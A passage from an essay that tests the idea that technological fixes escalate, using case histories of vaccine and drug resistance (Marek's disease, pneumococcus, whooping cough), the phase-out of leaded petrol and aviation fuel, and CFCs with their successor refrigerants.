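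The hepatitis B vaccine is a partial exception, because its protection depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and several single mutations let the virus escape. Doctors found escape mutants in vaccinated people soon after the vaccine came into use. Yet these mutants have not become a public health problem, and their share in vaccinated populations has been stable or falling. They may spread poorly, or each may escape the antibodies of only some people.

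The best evidence that timing matters comes from giving the same drug at different times. Patients who already had HIV and took zidovudine, an early HIV drug, on its own routinely developed resistant virus. Health workers who took it soon after an accidental exposure were one-fifth as likely to become infected as those who did not. However, Kennedy and Read warn that using a drug preventively can help resistant strains spread if they are already circulating. Breadth matters for preventive drugs as well. *A Darwinian model for the evolution of drug resistance to long-acting PrEP* simulated an injection that people receive every two months to prevent HIV. The virus quickly escaped a drug that worked against only a narrow range of variants, but a drug that worked against a broader range could suppress it.

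### Marek's disease: a vaccine that lets the virus spread

Marek's disease is a viral infection that causes paralysis and tumours in chickens. Poultry farmers began vaccinating against it in 1970 and their losses fell sharply, but within a decade the disease was breaking out in vaccinated flocks. As the virus evolved, two generations of vaccine became less protective. These vaccines keep birds alive but lack the main benefit of acting early, which is to stop the virus from multiplying and spreading.

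Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with five strains of the virus. The two deadliest killed every unvaccinated bird within ten days, before it had shed much virus. Most vaccinated birds survived these strains to the end of the experiment, almost two months later, and shed far more virus in total. In another experiment, Read and colleagues housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains did not spread to any of the healthy birds when the infected birds were unvaccinated, but they infected and killed all of the healthy birds when the infected birds were vaccinated.

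Vaccination can therefore keep strains in circulation that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to spread. Read and colleagues say that nobody may ever know whether it produced those strains. According to *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution*, the disease had already become much more severe in the early 1960s, when farmers began to keep large, crowded flocks. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, object that the general theory relies heavily on a particular trade-off between how well a strain spreads and how quickly it kills its host or the host recovers. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* argues that vaccination may also make the disease milder in other birds, because vaccinated birds often carry less virus at any one time and may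 pass on a smaller dose.

Farmers are still much better off than before 1970. In the United States, the share of chickens rejected at slaughter because of the disease has steadily declined, and newer vaccines keep the disease under control. But farmers could not safely stop vaccinating. The disease rarely killed until the 1950s, but some strains now in circulation kill up to 100% of unvaccinated birds. Ellul's point about dependence applies well here, though it fails for smallpox.

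### Pneumococcus: new strains in place of the old

*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, or pneumococcus, lives harmlessly in the noses and throats of many children, but sometimes causes meningitis and other severe infections. It has more than 100 types, each with a different sugar coating. The PCV7 vaccine trained the immune system to recognize the coatings of seven types. Those types became rarer, but others took their place, and about as many children carried the bacterium as before. Manufacturers responded with vaccines against 10, 13, 15 and 20 types.

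Kennedy and Read leave this kind of replacement out of their explanation because the vaccine still works against the types it was meant for. That is reasonable in a theory of resistance, but it hardly matters when judging the fix by the effort it needs, since manufacturers have to extend the vaccine whether the new strains evolved or were there all along. Some strains have also escaped in the strict sense, by acquiring the genes for another coating from a type the vaccine did not cover.

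Assad, La and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, studied how the replacement happened among French children between 2002 and 2023. They sorted the bacteria into lineages, or genetic families, and compared the real changes with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the families grew or shrank but each kept its original mix of coatings. In the second, each family stayed as common as before but its mix of coatings changed. The second scenario accounted for 82% of the change in the bacteria the children carried. Most of the old families had therefore survived the vaccine with different coatings, although the figure doesn't separate bacteria that had acquired a new coating from relatives that already had one.

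Pneumococcal vaccines need repeated redesign, but replacement has offset only part of their benefit. *Global impact of 10- and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines on pneumococcal meningitis* found that, six years after countries introduced the 10- or 13-type vaccine, pneumococcal meningitis in children under five had fallen by 48% to 74%.

### Whooping cough: one bacterium, several fixes

A weakness of all these comparisons is that vaccines may look durable because researchers have succeeded mainly against microbes that cannot easily change. Effective vaccines against HIV, hepatitis C and malaria have been very hard to develop because these microbes vary so much. Measles and smallpox had not evolved in thousands of years to evade the immunity of people who had recovered from them, and their vaccines produce similar immunity. Whooping cough offers a comparison that avoids part of this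 problem, because doctors have used two designs of vaccine and a class of drugs against the same bacterium, *Bordetella pertussis*.

The original whooping cough vaccine consisted of whole killed bacteria. Many countries later replaced it with an acellular vaccine, made of a few purified proteins, which protects against illness but may not prevent infection. The newer vaccine therefore gives the immune system fewer targets and the bacterium more opportunity to multiply. After the change, strains that don't make pertactin, one of the proteins in the vaccine, became more common in several countries. These strains outcompete ordinary ones in vaccinated mice but lose to them in unvaccinated mice. Doctors have found them more than twice as often in vaccinated patients as in unvaccinated ones. *Pertussis resurgence*, a review published in 2025, reports that the genes for proteins in the acellular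 vaccine have also evolved markedly faster than those for other surface proteins.

Whooping cough has become more common again in many countries, but it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the bacterium's evolution. Immunity from the acellular vaccine also wears off, and fewer people are getting vaccinated in some places. Vaccination still greatly reduces the risk of severe disease, even from the changed strains.

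Resistance to the usual drugs for whooping cough, the macrolide antibiotics, is more damaging to the individual patient. One kind of mutation, A2047G, is enough to cause it. Doctors first identified a resistant strain in the United States in 1994, according to *Clinical characteristics and macrolide resistance analysis of pertussis in children*. During a large outbreak in Peru, Juscamayta-López, Valdivia and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Macrolide-Resistant Bordetella pertussis, Peru, 2025*, found the mutation in 21 of 68 patients. They grew bacteria from seven samples, and azithromycin, which most of the patients with resistant strains had received, had no visible effect on any of the seven. Three of the seven strains also had a broken pertactin gene. Peru gives children the whole-cell vaccine, so the team thinks those strains had lost pertactin before they reached the country.

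The bacterium could evolve throughout, but how it changed and how much protection people lost depended on what they used against it. Whether a fix triggers escalation therefore depends partly on its design, as well as on whether the target can evolve. The most durable design may have other drawbacks, however. For example, countries adopted the acellular vaccine because they were concerned about the safety of the whole-cell one.

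## Lead in petrol: a harmful additive removed

Once refiners stop adding lead to petrol, cars stop emitting it. The fix lasts because lead, unlike a microbe, cannot evolve a way round it. Leaded petrol is still a difficult case, because the lead prevented engine knock and refiners had to replace it with something that might also do harm. Lead was also a very bad technological fix itself.

### A fix for engine knock

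In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. The harder the engine squeezes, the more work it gets from the same fuel. For an idealised engine,

efficiency = 1 − *r*^(−0.4),

where *r* is the compression ratio, the volume of the mixture before squeezing divided by its volume afterwards. Raising *r* from 4 to 8 raises the efficiency from 43% to 56%, so the engine does about a third more work on each litre. But squeezing heats the mixture, and some of it may explode before the flame from the spark arrives. This is knock, which makes a metallic rattle and can wreck an engine. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock. A fuel rated 90 behaves like a mixture of 90% iso-octane, which resists knock well, and 10% heptane, which hardly resists it at all.

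In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer who later also developed CFCs, found that a very small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped knock. The American Chemical Society's *Getting the Lead Out* credits the additive with doubling an engine's horsepower, which seems too high if the only other change is a higher compression ratio. Lead was attractive mainly because it raised octane more cheaply than alcohols and other additives did (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, nearly all American petrol contained lead within a few years.

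The lead added to prevent knock also left deposits in the engine, so manufacturers added a second chemical, ethylene dibromide, to carry the lead out through the exhaust. This protected engines but sent more lead into the air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later described ethylene dibromide as a suspected human carcinogen.

### Deaths and assurances

In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive, and dozens more fell ill, some with violent delusions. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its makers suspended sales. The Surgeon General, who headed the federal public health service, called a conference in May 1925. The manufacturers argued that the danger was confined to factories, where they could control it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison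 the public too slowly for anyone to notice. A committee of experts then examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also asked the government to keep studying the question as the use of leaded petrol spread, but for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

Lead was known to be poisonous long before it was added to petrol, so Newell and Rogers are too generous when they say that people used it partly because they were ignorant of its dangers. *Ethyl lead gas history* points out that lead poisoning had been a familiar disease of workers since Roman times, and *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded petrol, quotes an 1857 issue of *Scientific American* that called all compounds of lead poisonous. But nobody had measured the effects on a whole population of breathing in a little lead every day. The industry's leading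 scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that some lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a fairly high threshold.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged the first of these claims. He had learned how widespread lead contamination was while measuring the age of the Earth, because stray lead kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he argued that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. If he was right, Kehoe had been studying contaminated people and treating their lead levels as normal.

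The physician Herbert Needleman challenged the threshold. Blood shows only recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns and measured the lead in them. In 1979 they reported that the children with the most lead scored about four points lower on an IQ test than those with the least, although none had obvious symptoms. Poor children tend to have both more lead in their bodies and other disadvantages, so the result depended on how well the team had adjusted for family background. Critics disputed that adjustment for years.

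Later research lowered the level of lead considered dangerous. According to the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, nobody in 1978 had shown harm to children's thinking below 50 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dl). That year the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) recommended follow-up tests for children above 30 µg/dl. The CDC lowered the figure to 25 in 1985, and since 2021 it has used 3.5 to identify children with unusually high exposure.

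### Catalytic converters and falling limits

The catalytic converter created the first effective pressure to remove lead from petrol. American carmakers fitted converters from the 1975 model year to reduce smog. Converters clean exhaust by passing it over a metal catalyst, which lead ruins, so the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel and carmakers to design filler inlets that accepted only the narrower unleaded nozzle. Demand for leaded petrol fell as drivers replaced their old cars.

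In 1973 EPA also ordered refiners to use less lead to protect public health. The additive's manufacturers sued. A panel of judges first sided with them, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) records, but the full court upheld the rules. After several postponements, the limits took effect in 1979.

| Date | Federal rule for larger refiners |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over all petrol (0.8 for the first year if the refiner made more unleaded) |
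| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | Ban on lead in petrol for road vehicles |

The limit seems to rise in 1982 because EPA stopped averaging lead over all petrol and began counting only leaded petrol. Under the earlier rule, a refiner could comply by making more unleaded petrol, without reducing the lead in leaded petrol. The new limit was 1.1 grams per leaded gallon. If half of all petrol is unleaded, that averages 0.55 grams per gallon over the total, so the new limit was at first about as strict as the old one. It became stricter as leaded sales fell.

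The rules were nearly weakened. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to relax them. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, finds it surprising that many refiners who had long opposed regulation came to oppose relaxing it. Newell and Rogers attribute this to several large refiners that had already bought equipment for making high-octane petrol with little lead and did not want smaller competitors to escape the same expense. Health evidence and public opposition also mattered. A court that reviewed the 1982 rules, in a ruling printed by Environmental Law Reporter (1983), noted that all 60 comments from independent health professionals opposed relaxing the limit, and said the evidence "would justify EPA in banning lead from gasoline entirely".

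### Trading the right to use lead

The EPA made the limits easier to meet by letting refiners trade lead credits. Suppose two refiners each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol under the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, so each may use 11 million grams of lead. One has modern equipment and needs only 9 million grams. The other needs 13 million, so it buys the unused 2 million. Total lead stays at 22 million grams, but the refiner that can cut lead more cheaply does more of the cutting. Credits cost less than a cent per gram at first, so this purchase would have cost under $20,000.

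In 1985 EPA also let refiners save credits to use over the next two years, when the limit would be much lower. They saved credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead. By the second quarter of 1987, refiners were trading rights equal to more than half of the lead they used. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and saving credits cut the cost of the phase-out by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Trading caused some problems. The limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, so anyone who diluted leaded petrol with alcohol could earn credits. Large service stations began doing this, and within a year or so about 600 of them were reporting to EPA, in addition to the about 250 refineries it had expected. Many of the reports were full of errors, and some firms claimed credits for petrol they had never made. EPA began auditing firms it suspected of violations, and in 1987 it proposed penalties of more than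 $54 million.

The fix for pollution led to a market in credits, the market to fraud, and the fraud to audits. This sequence resembles the escalation that Ellul predicted, but it stopped when the last credits expired at the end of 1987. From 1988, every refinery had to meet the 0.1-gram limit by itself.

Newell and Rogers report that the rules for refiners, including the limits and the trading scheme, accounted for about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel.

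### Did petrol put the lead in people's blood?

The main American evidence came from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II), which examined people in 64 areas between 1976 and 1980. Annest, Mahaffey and colleagues report in *Blood Lead Levels for Persons 6 Months-74 Years of Age* that researchers asked 16,563 people for blood to test for lead and analysed samples from 9,933 of them. The average blood lead level was 13.9 µg/dl overall. Among children under six, it was 14.9 µg/dl for white children and 20.9 µg/dl for black children.

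Average blood lead fell by 36.7% over the four-year survey, from 15.8 to 10.0 µg/dl, according to preliminary CDC figures. Lead in petrol also fell sharply over the same period. In 1983, Annest and others reported that the decline in blood lead remained after they adjusted for age, sex, race, income, region, season and whether people lived in a city.

The survey couldn't prove that petrol was the cause. About 40% of the people chosen gave no usable blood sample, and although they resembled the rest in race, sex and income, they may have differed in other ways. The survey measured each person once, so it didn't track anyone's blood lead as the petrol changed. The teams also moved round the country, so people tested late lived in different places from people tested early. Above all, any two quantities that fall over the same four years will be correlated, even if they are unrelated.

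Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) tried to rule out other explanations in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the study that EPA prepared for the 1985 limits. They found that blood lead rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell again in winter, a pattern that a steady improvement in diet or housing would not produce. They also compared each blood sample with petrol sales in the same month and in each of the two months before. Lead in the blood halves in about 30 days, and the average sample, taken mid-month, would have had little time to reflect that month's sales. Sales from one month earlier should therefore matter most, and sales from two months earlier about half as much, which is what they found. If petrol sales had only tracked the passing of time, all three months should have predicted blood lead equally well.

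The removal of old lead paint, the best-known rival explanation for the fall in blood lead, did not fit the data. Removal programmes had reached fewer than 0.2% of the homes with such paint, while blood lead fell by 42% in children and 37% in adults, who rarely ingest paint.

The size of the fall in blood lead also roughly matched the cut in petrol lead. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that every 100 tonnes of lead used in petrol per day raised white Americans' blood lead by 2.14 µg/dl. In late 1978 refiners were using about 435 tonnes a day, which would account for 9.3 µg/dl. By the spring of 1980 they were using half as much, so blood lead should have fallen by about 4.6 µg/dl, which is most of the fall that CDC reported. Some agreement was to be expected, because the estimate came from the same survey. But separate records of black children in Chicago gave almost the same estimate, 2.08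 µg/dl per 100 tonnes.

The most direct evidence came from Turin, where Facchetti and Geiss arranged for local petrol to contain lead with a different mix of isotopes, or atomic varieties. The mix in people's blood then changed too, showing that at least a quarter of the lead in their blood came from petrol. The true share was probably higher, because the mix was still changing when the experiment ended. Schwartz and colleagues put petrol's share of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s at 50% in one place and 60% in another. Petrol was clearly a major source, but its exact share was uncertain.

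Blood lead kept falling. *Blood lead levels in the US population* (1994) reports an average of 2.8 µg/dl for 1988–91, and national surveys in the late 2010s found an average below 1. Other changes helped, such as the end of lead solder in food cans. Some of the later decline was delayed because bones store lead and release it for years, as Georgia Tech's *lead reductions* notes.

### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

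Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model of the refining industry to find the cheapest way of making the same fuels with less lead. They then put a money value on some of the benefits. These are their estimates for 1986, the first full year of the 0.1-gram limit.

| Item | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
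| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |
| Benefits minus costs | 7,213 |

(The items add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.)

Three-quarters of the benefits come from lower blood pressure, the least certain item. The team predicted that the rule would prevent about 5,000 deaths among these men that year and valued each prevented death at $1 million. The studies behind this prediction were so new that EPA declined to rely on them when it set the limit. Newell and Rogers concluded that the benefits were probably ten times the costs, but that ratio includes the blood pressure benefits. Without them, the benefits are still about three times the costs.

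The figure for children is probably too low. The team expected the rule to bring 172,000 children below 25 µg/dl in 1986, and counted savings of $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching for each. It left out the value of preventing lasting damage and any benefit to children already below 25 µg/dl.

The two items for vehicles come to $1,101 million, more than the refining costs. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so on these figures the rule would have covered its costs even if lead were harmless to people. Drivers had little chance to notice this, because leaded petrol was about seven cents a gallon cheaper at the pump, although the difference in production cost was under two cents. In 1983 about 15% of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which damaged their converters. EPA expected the 0.1-gram limit to end most of this misfuelling, since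 leaded petrol would no longer be cheaper to make.

EPA considered a complete ban for 1988, but some older engines relied on lead to protect their valve seats from wear. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report to Congress, says EPA had concluded that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams of lead per gallon. The agency therefore kept the limit at 0.1 grams. Hardly any leaded petrol remained when the ban came in 1996.

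Schwartz (1994) later compared this success with the slow removal of lead paint from American homes. He partly credited the detailed estimates of benefits, which left opponents arguing mainly about timing. The number of places involved must also have mattered, since EPA had to change practices at only a few hundred refineries, whereas about 30 million homes contained lead paint.

More than a hundred countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021.

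### What replaced the octane

Newell and Rogers describe how American refiners replaced the octane they lost in the final phase-out. About 40% came from isomerisation, which rearranges straight-chain molecules into branched ones that resist knock better. Another 30% came mostly from several other refining processes. Additives, including MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether), supplied about a third.

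Isomerisation adds no new kind of substance to petrol, because ordinary petrol already contains branched molecules. Another process, reforming, produces aromatics, ring-shaped molecules that raise octane. One of them, benzene, causes leukaemia. Replacing lead with aromatics might have become a serious regrettable substitution, but EPA later limited benzene in petrol, and refiners can remove much of it. Schwartz and colleagues also expected the 1985 rule to reduce benzene emissions, because more cars would have working converters.

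MTBE did more obvious damage. It dissolves easily in water, so when an underground petrol tank leaks, MTBE travels further and faster through the soil than most of the fuel. Even a trace makes water taste and smell of solvent. In 1996 the city of Santa Monica, California, had to shut wells that had supplied about half its drinking water. Evidence that MTBE harms people at such concentrations is weak, but the contaminated water is unpleasant to drink and expensive to clean up. California and New York banned MTBE from 2004.

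Lead removal was only partly to blame. The use of MTBE grew greatly in the 1990s, after Congress required petrol in polluted cities to contain oxygen so that it would burn more cleanly. In 2005 Congress dropped that requirement and told refiners to use more renewable fuel, and most of them soon replaced MTBE with ethanol. Ethanol now makes up about a tenth of American petrol. Growing maize for it takes land and fertiliser, and researchers disagree about whether it reduces greenhouse gas emissions at all. But much of this burden comes from farm and energy policy, since refiners would not need so much ethanol merely to replace lead. (Midgley had worked on ethanol as a remedy for knock before he settled on lead.)

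The successive fixes for knock left behind very unequal problems. Lead cured knock but lowered children's intelligence across whole countries and, if EPA's estimate was roughly right, killed thousands of Americans a year. MTBE replaced some of the lead and spoiled wells, but no comparable toll from it has come to light. Ethanol then replaced MTBE and took up farmland. Someone who shares Ellul's view could present this as one long chain, and as a list of problems it fits the escalation thesis well, but the list ignores how much the problems differ in size. In the terms of the first section, where *m* stands for the problems that each fix leaves behind, *m* was far above 1 when lead cured knock and well below 1 when other sources of octane replaced lead.

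The end of leaded petrol on the roads is therefore close to a bounded success. Refiners still pay a little more for octane, but on EPA's figures drivers save more than that on repairs and fuel. The ban needs little enforcement because lead would ruin the catalytic converters in modern cars, so a refiner who brought it back would have few customers. One lasting harm is the lead that had already settled on the ground, which stopping the emissions did not remove. The 1983 court ruling cites measurements that found two to three times as much lead in the front yards of city homes as in the back yards.

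### Leaded aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol, although airliners use jet fuel, which contains no lead. The standard grade, 100LL, may contain about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, nearly twice what EPA allowed in leaded car petrol in 1982. EPA estimated that these aircraft emitted 470 tons of lead in 2017, about 70% of the lead entering US air. That is well under 1% of the annual rate at which American refiners were adding lead to petrol in late 1978, but most of the exposure is among people who live or work near small airports. In 2023 EPA formally concluded that lead from these aircraft endangers public health.

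A 2024 law requires the Federal Aviation Administration to work with the industry towards replacing leaded fuel by 2030. FAA (2026) announced its final plan for the change on 30 July. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, notes that the plan does not settle detailed schedules for the national change or for Alaska, where the goal is 2032. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*, reports that the FAA's deputy administrator called the current timetable aggressive.

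Pilots can already buy some unleaded fuel. *Boulder Adds UL94 Under Transition Plan* (Ryan, 2026) describes a Colorado airport that now sells a 94-octane grade. Many light aircraft can use it, but those with high-compression engines, which burn most aviation petrol, need 100 octane. The FAA is testing the performance and compatibility of the three candidate unleaded fuels for these engines. One contains ethers, according to AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*. MTBE is also an ether, so leaking airport tanks could repeat the earlier problem on a small scale. The three fuels also cannot be mixed with one another, which matters to pilots who refuel at several airports.

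Approval is slow because knock can destroy an engine in flight. A new fuel must also suit the tanks, seals and hoses of aircraft that may be fifty years old. Regulators can approve a fuel for particular models of engine and airframe. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* that the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to the approval for one of the three fuels in July 2026.

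Piston aircraft lack two of the things that helped remove lead from car fuel. They have no catalytic converters for leaded fuel to ruin, and their owners keep them for decades, so replacing the fleet would take far longer than it did with cars. Until suitable unleaded fuel is widely available, the FAA also requires airports that have accepted federal grants to keep selling leaded fuel. This protects pilots who have no alternative yet, but it also lets others delay switching.

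## CFCs: a treaty and a chain of substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, began as a fix for dangerous refrigerators. A refrigerator carries heat away by letting a fluid evaporate inside the cabinet and condense outside it. In the 1920s manufacturers mostly used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide as the fluid. All three are poisonous, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn, so a leak could kill a family in its sleep. CFCs, which Thomas Midgley helped to develop in 1928, don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and to clean circuit boards.

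CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe indoors but also lets them last long enough to reach the ozone layer and damage it. After governments agreed to phase them out, the chemical industry moved to a second family of gases, then a third, and is now moving to a fourth. The ozone layer is recovering, even though this series of substitutes looks like a near-ideal example of the escalation thesis.

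### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Sunlight constantly makes ozone and natural reactions remove it, so the amount stays fairly steady unless something speeds up the removal.

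Rain doesn't wash CFCs out of the air, and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so winds eventually carry them into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is a catalyst. It destroys an ozone molecule in the first step and comes out of the second unchanged, so it can destroy another. The cycle stops only when the atom reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms a more stable compound. If the chance of this is *p* in each round, the atom completes about 1/*p* rounds on average, and the usual textbook figure is 100,000. At that rate, the chlorine in one kilogram of CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, can destroy about 80 tonnes of ozone.

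The worst losses occur over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates a mass of extremely cold air in which thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks. (Free oxygen atoms are scarce there, so the chlorine is mostly released by a reaction between two ClO molecules.)

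The damage continues long after emissions stop. If a gas has an average lifetime of *τ* years, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*). CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 102 years, so 61% of what is in the air now will still be there in 50 years.

### From a prediction to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted this damage in *Nature* in 1974, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. They knew that CFC-11, another common CFC, had spread throughout the lower atmosphere, and asked what would eventually happen to it. CFC makers called the idea unproven. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and a few other countries followed, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

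In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third in October, the Antarctic spring. Models had predicted a slow loss of a few per cent worldwide, and none had predicted a hole. Scientists disagreed about the cause, and some thought changes in the winds could explain the hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying into the hole to investigate the cause. Measurements from the flights showed chlorine monoxide rising steeply where ozone fell, which settled most of the argument.

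The original treaty required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But it let governments tighten the limits later. They can speed up the schedule for a listed substance through an adjustment, which binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on whether changes are needed. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

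The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, and more of them as membership grew. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. From 1990 they also got money from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the added cost of switching to other substances. In all, 198 parties have ratified the original text.

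Industry's attitude changed as well. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they were a cheap commodity that brought in only a few per cent of its sales. Replacements would be more expensive and firms could patent them, but nobody would buy them while CFCs stayed on the market. Companies with good research laboratories could therefore gain from a ban that also bound their competitors. American producers publicly supported international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. Industry showed the same interest three decades later, when President Trump signed a law restricting a later generation of refrigerants at the request of industry groups, as Durwood Zaelke, a campaigner for the treaty, told Bartels in *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*.

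### Four generations of refrigerant

Chemists made the replacements safer for ozone by changing a few atoms. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which lets natural reactions break down most of the gas before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) also have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which makes them break down within days or weeks.

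The table compares a common refrigerant from each family, along with propane, on two measures. Ozone-depletion potential is the amount of ozone that one kilogram of a gas destroys, relative to one kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential is the warming that one kilogram of a gas causes over 100 years, relative to one kilogram of carbon dioxide. The values for the CFC, HCFC and HFC are the ones the treaty uses, which scientists have since revised somewhat.

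| Refrigerant | Lifetime in air | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential | Main breakdown products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | About 100 years | 1 | 10,900 | Chlorine, hydrogen fluoride, carbon dioxide |
| HCFC-22 | About 12 years | 0.055 | 1,810 | Hydrogen chloride, hydrogen fluoride, carbon dioxide |
| HFC-134a | About 14 years | 0 | 1,430 | Hydrogen fluoride and carbon dioxide; 7–20% of molecules form trifluoroacetic acid |
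| HFO-1234yf | Under two weeks | 0 | Below 1 | Nearly all molecules form trifluoroacetic acid |
| Propane | About two weeks | 0 | Below 5 | Carbon dioxide, water |

Warming potential falls at every step from CFC-12 to HFO-1234yf, ending near zero. Ozone-depletion potential is already zero for HFC-134a, one step earlier. However, the amount of trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) formed increases. If half a kilogram of CFC-12 leaks from a car's air conditioner, it warms the climate as much as 5.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide and forms no TFA. The same amount of HFC-134a is equivalent to 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide and forms between 40 and 110 grams of TFA. With HFO-1234yf, the warming is negligible, but the leak forms about half a kilogram of TFA, because molecules of the two compounds weigh almost the same.

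The figures per kilogram don't account for how much of each gas people use. In 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), an anniversary report by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Total warming from HFCs was therefore rising, even though each kilogram did less damage than the CFC it replaced.

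In October 2016, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs into the treaty. HFCs were the first gases the treaty controlled that don't themselves deplete ozone. Rich countries must cut HFC production and use by 85% by 2036, and poorer ones by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. So far 175 countries have ratified the amendment. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat reports that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion.

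### Trifluoroacetic acid

TFA forms in the air, dissolves in rain and ends up in soil, plants, lakes and groundwater. Hardly anything in nature breaks it down. Broader definitions of PFAS, the large group of persistent fluorine compounds often called "forever chemicals", include TFA and many of the gases that produce it. The treaty's members heard in a November 2025 presentation that nearly one-third of the controlled gases can count as PFAS (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

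Hart and others (2026, *Geophysical Research Letters*) estimated that the longer-lived replacement gases and some related anaesthetics produced 335,500 tonnes of TFA from 2000 to 2022, an average of about 14,600 tonnes a year. They used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate how these gases break down and where the resulting acid lands.

That total is uncertain, partly because chemists know only that between 7% and 20% of HFC-134a molecules become TFA. The estimate also leaves out other sources, including some pesticides and HFO-1234yf, which breaks down too fast to count among the longer-lived gases. Even if HFC-134a emissions stopped, the gas already in the air would keep forming TFA for decades.

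If 14,600 tonnes of TFA were spread evenly through a year's rain and snow, the concentration would be about 0.03 micrograms per litre. Real concentrations vary widely by location, and German rain collected in 2018 and 2019 contained roughly ten times as much. Official bodies disagree about how toxic TFA is. In 2020 Germany's environment agency set a drinking water guide value of 60 micrograms per litre, based on a long feeding study in rats. Two years later the Dutch public health institute proposed 2.2 micrograms per litre, on the assumption that TFA is one five-hundredth as potent as PFOA, a much more toxic PFAS. The German rain was well below both values.

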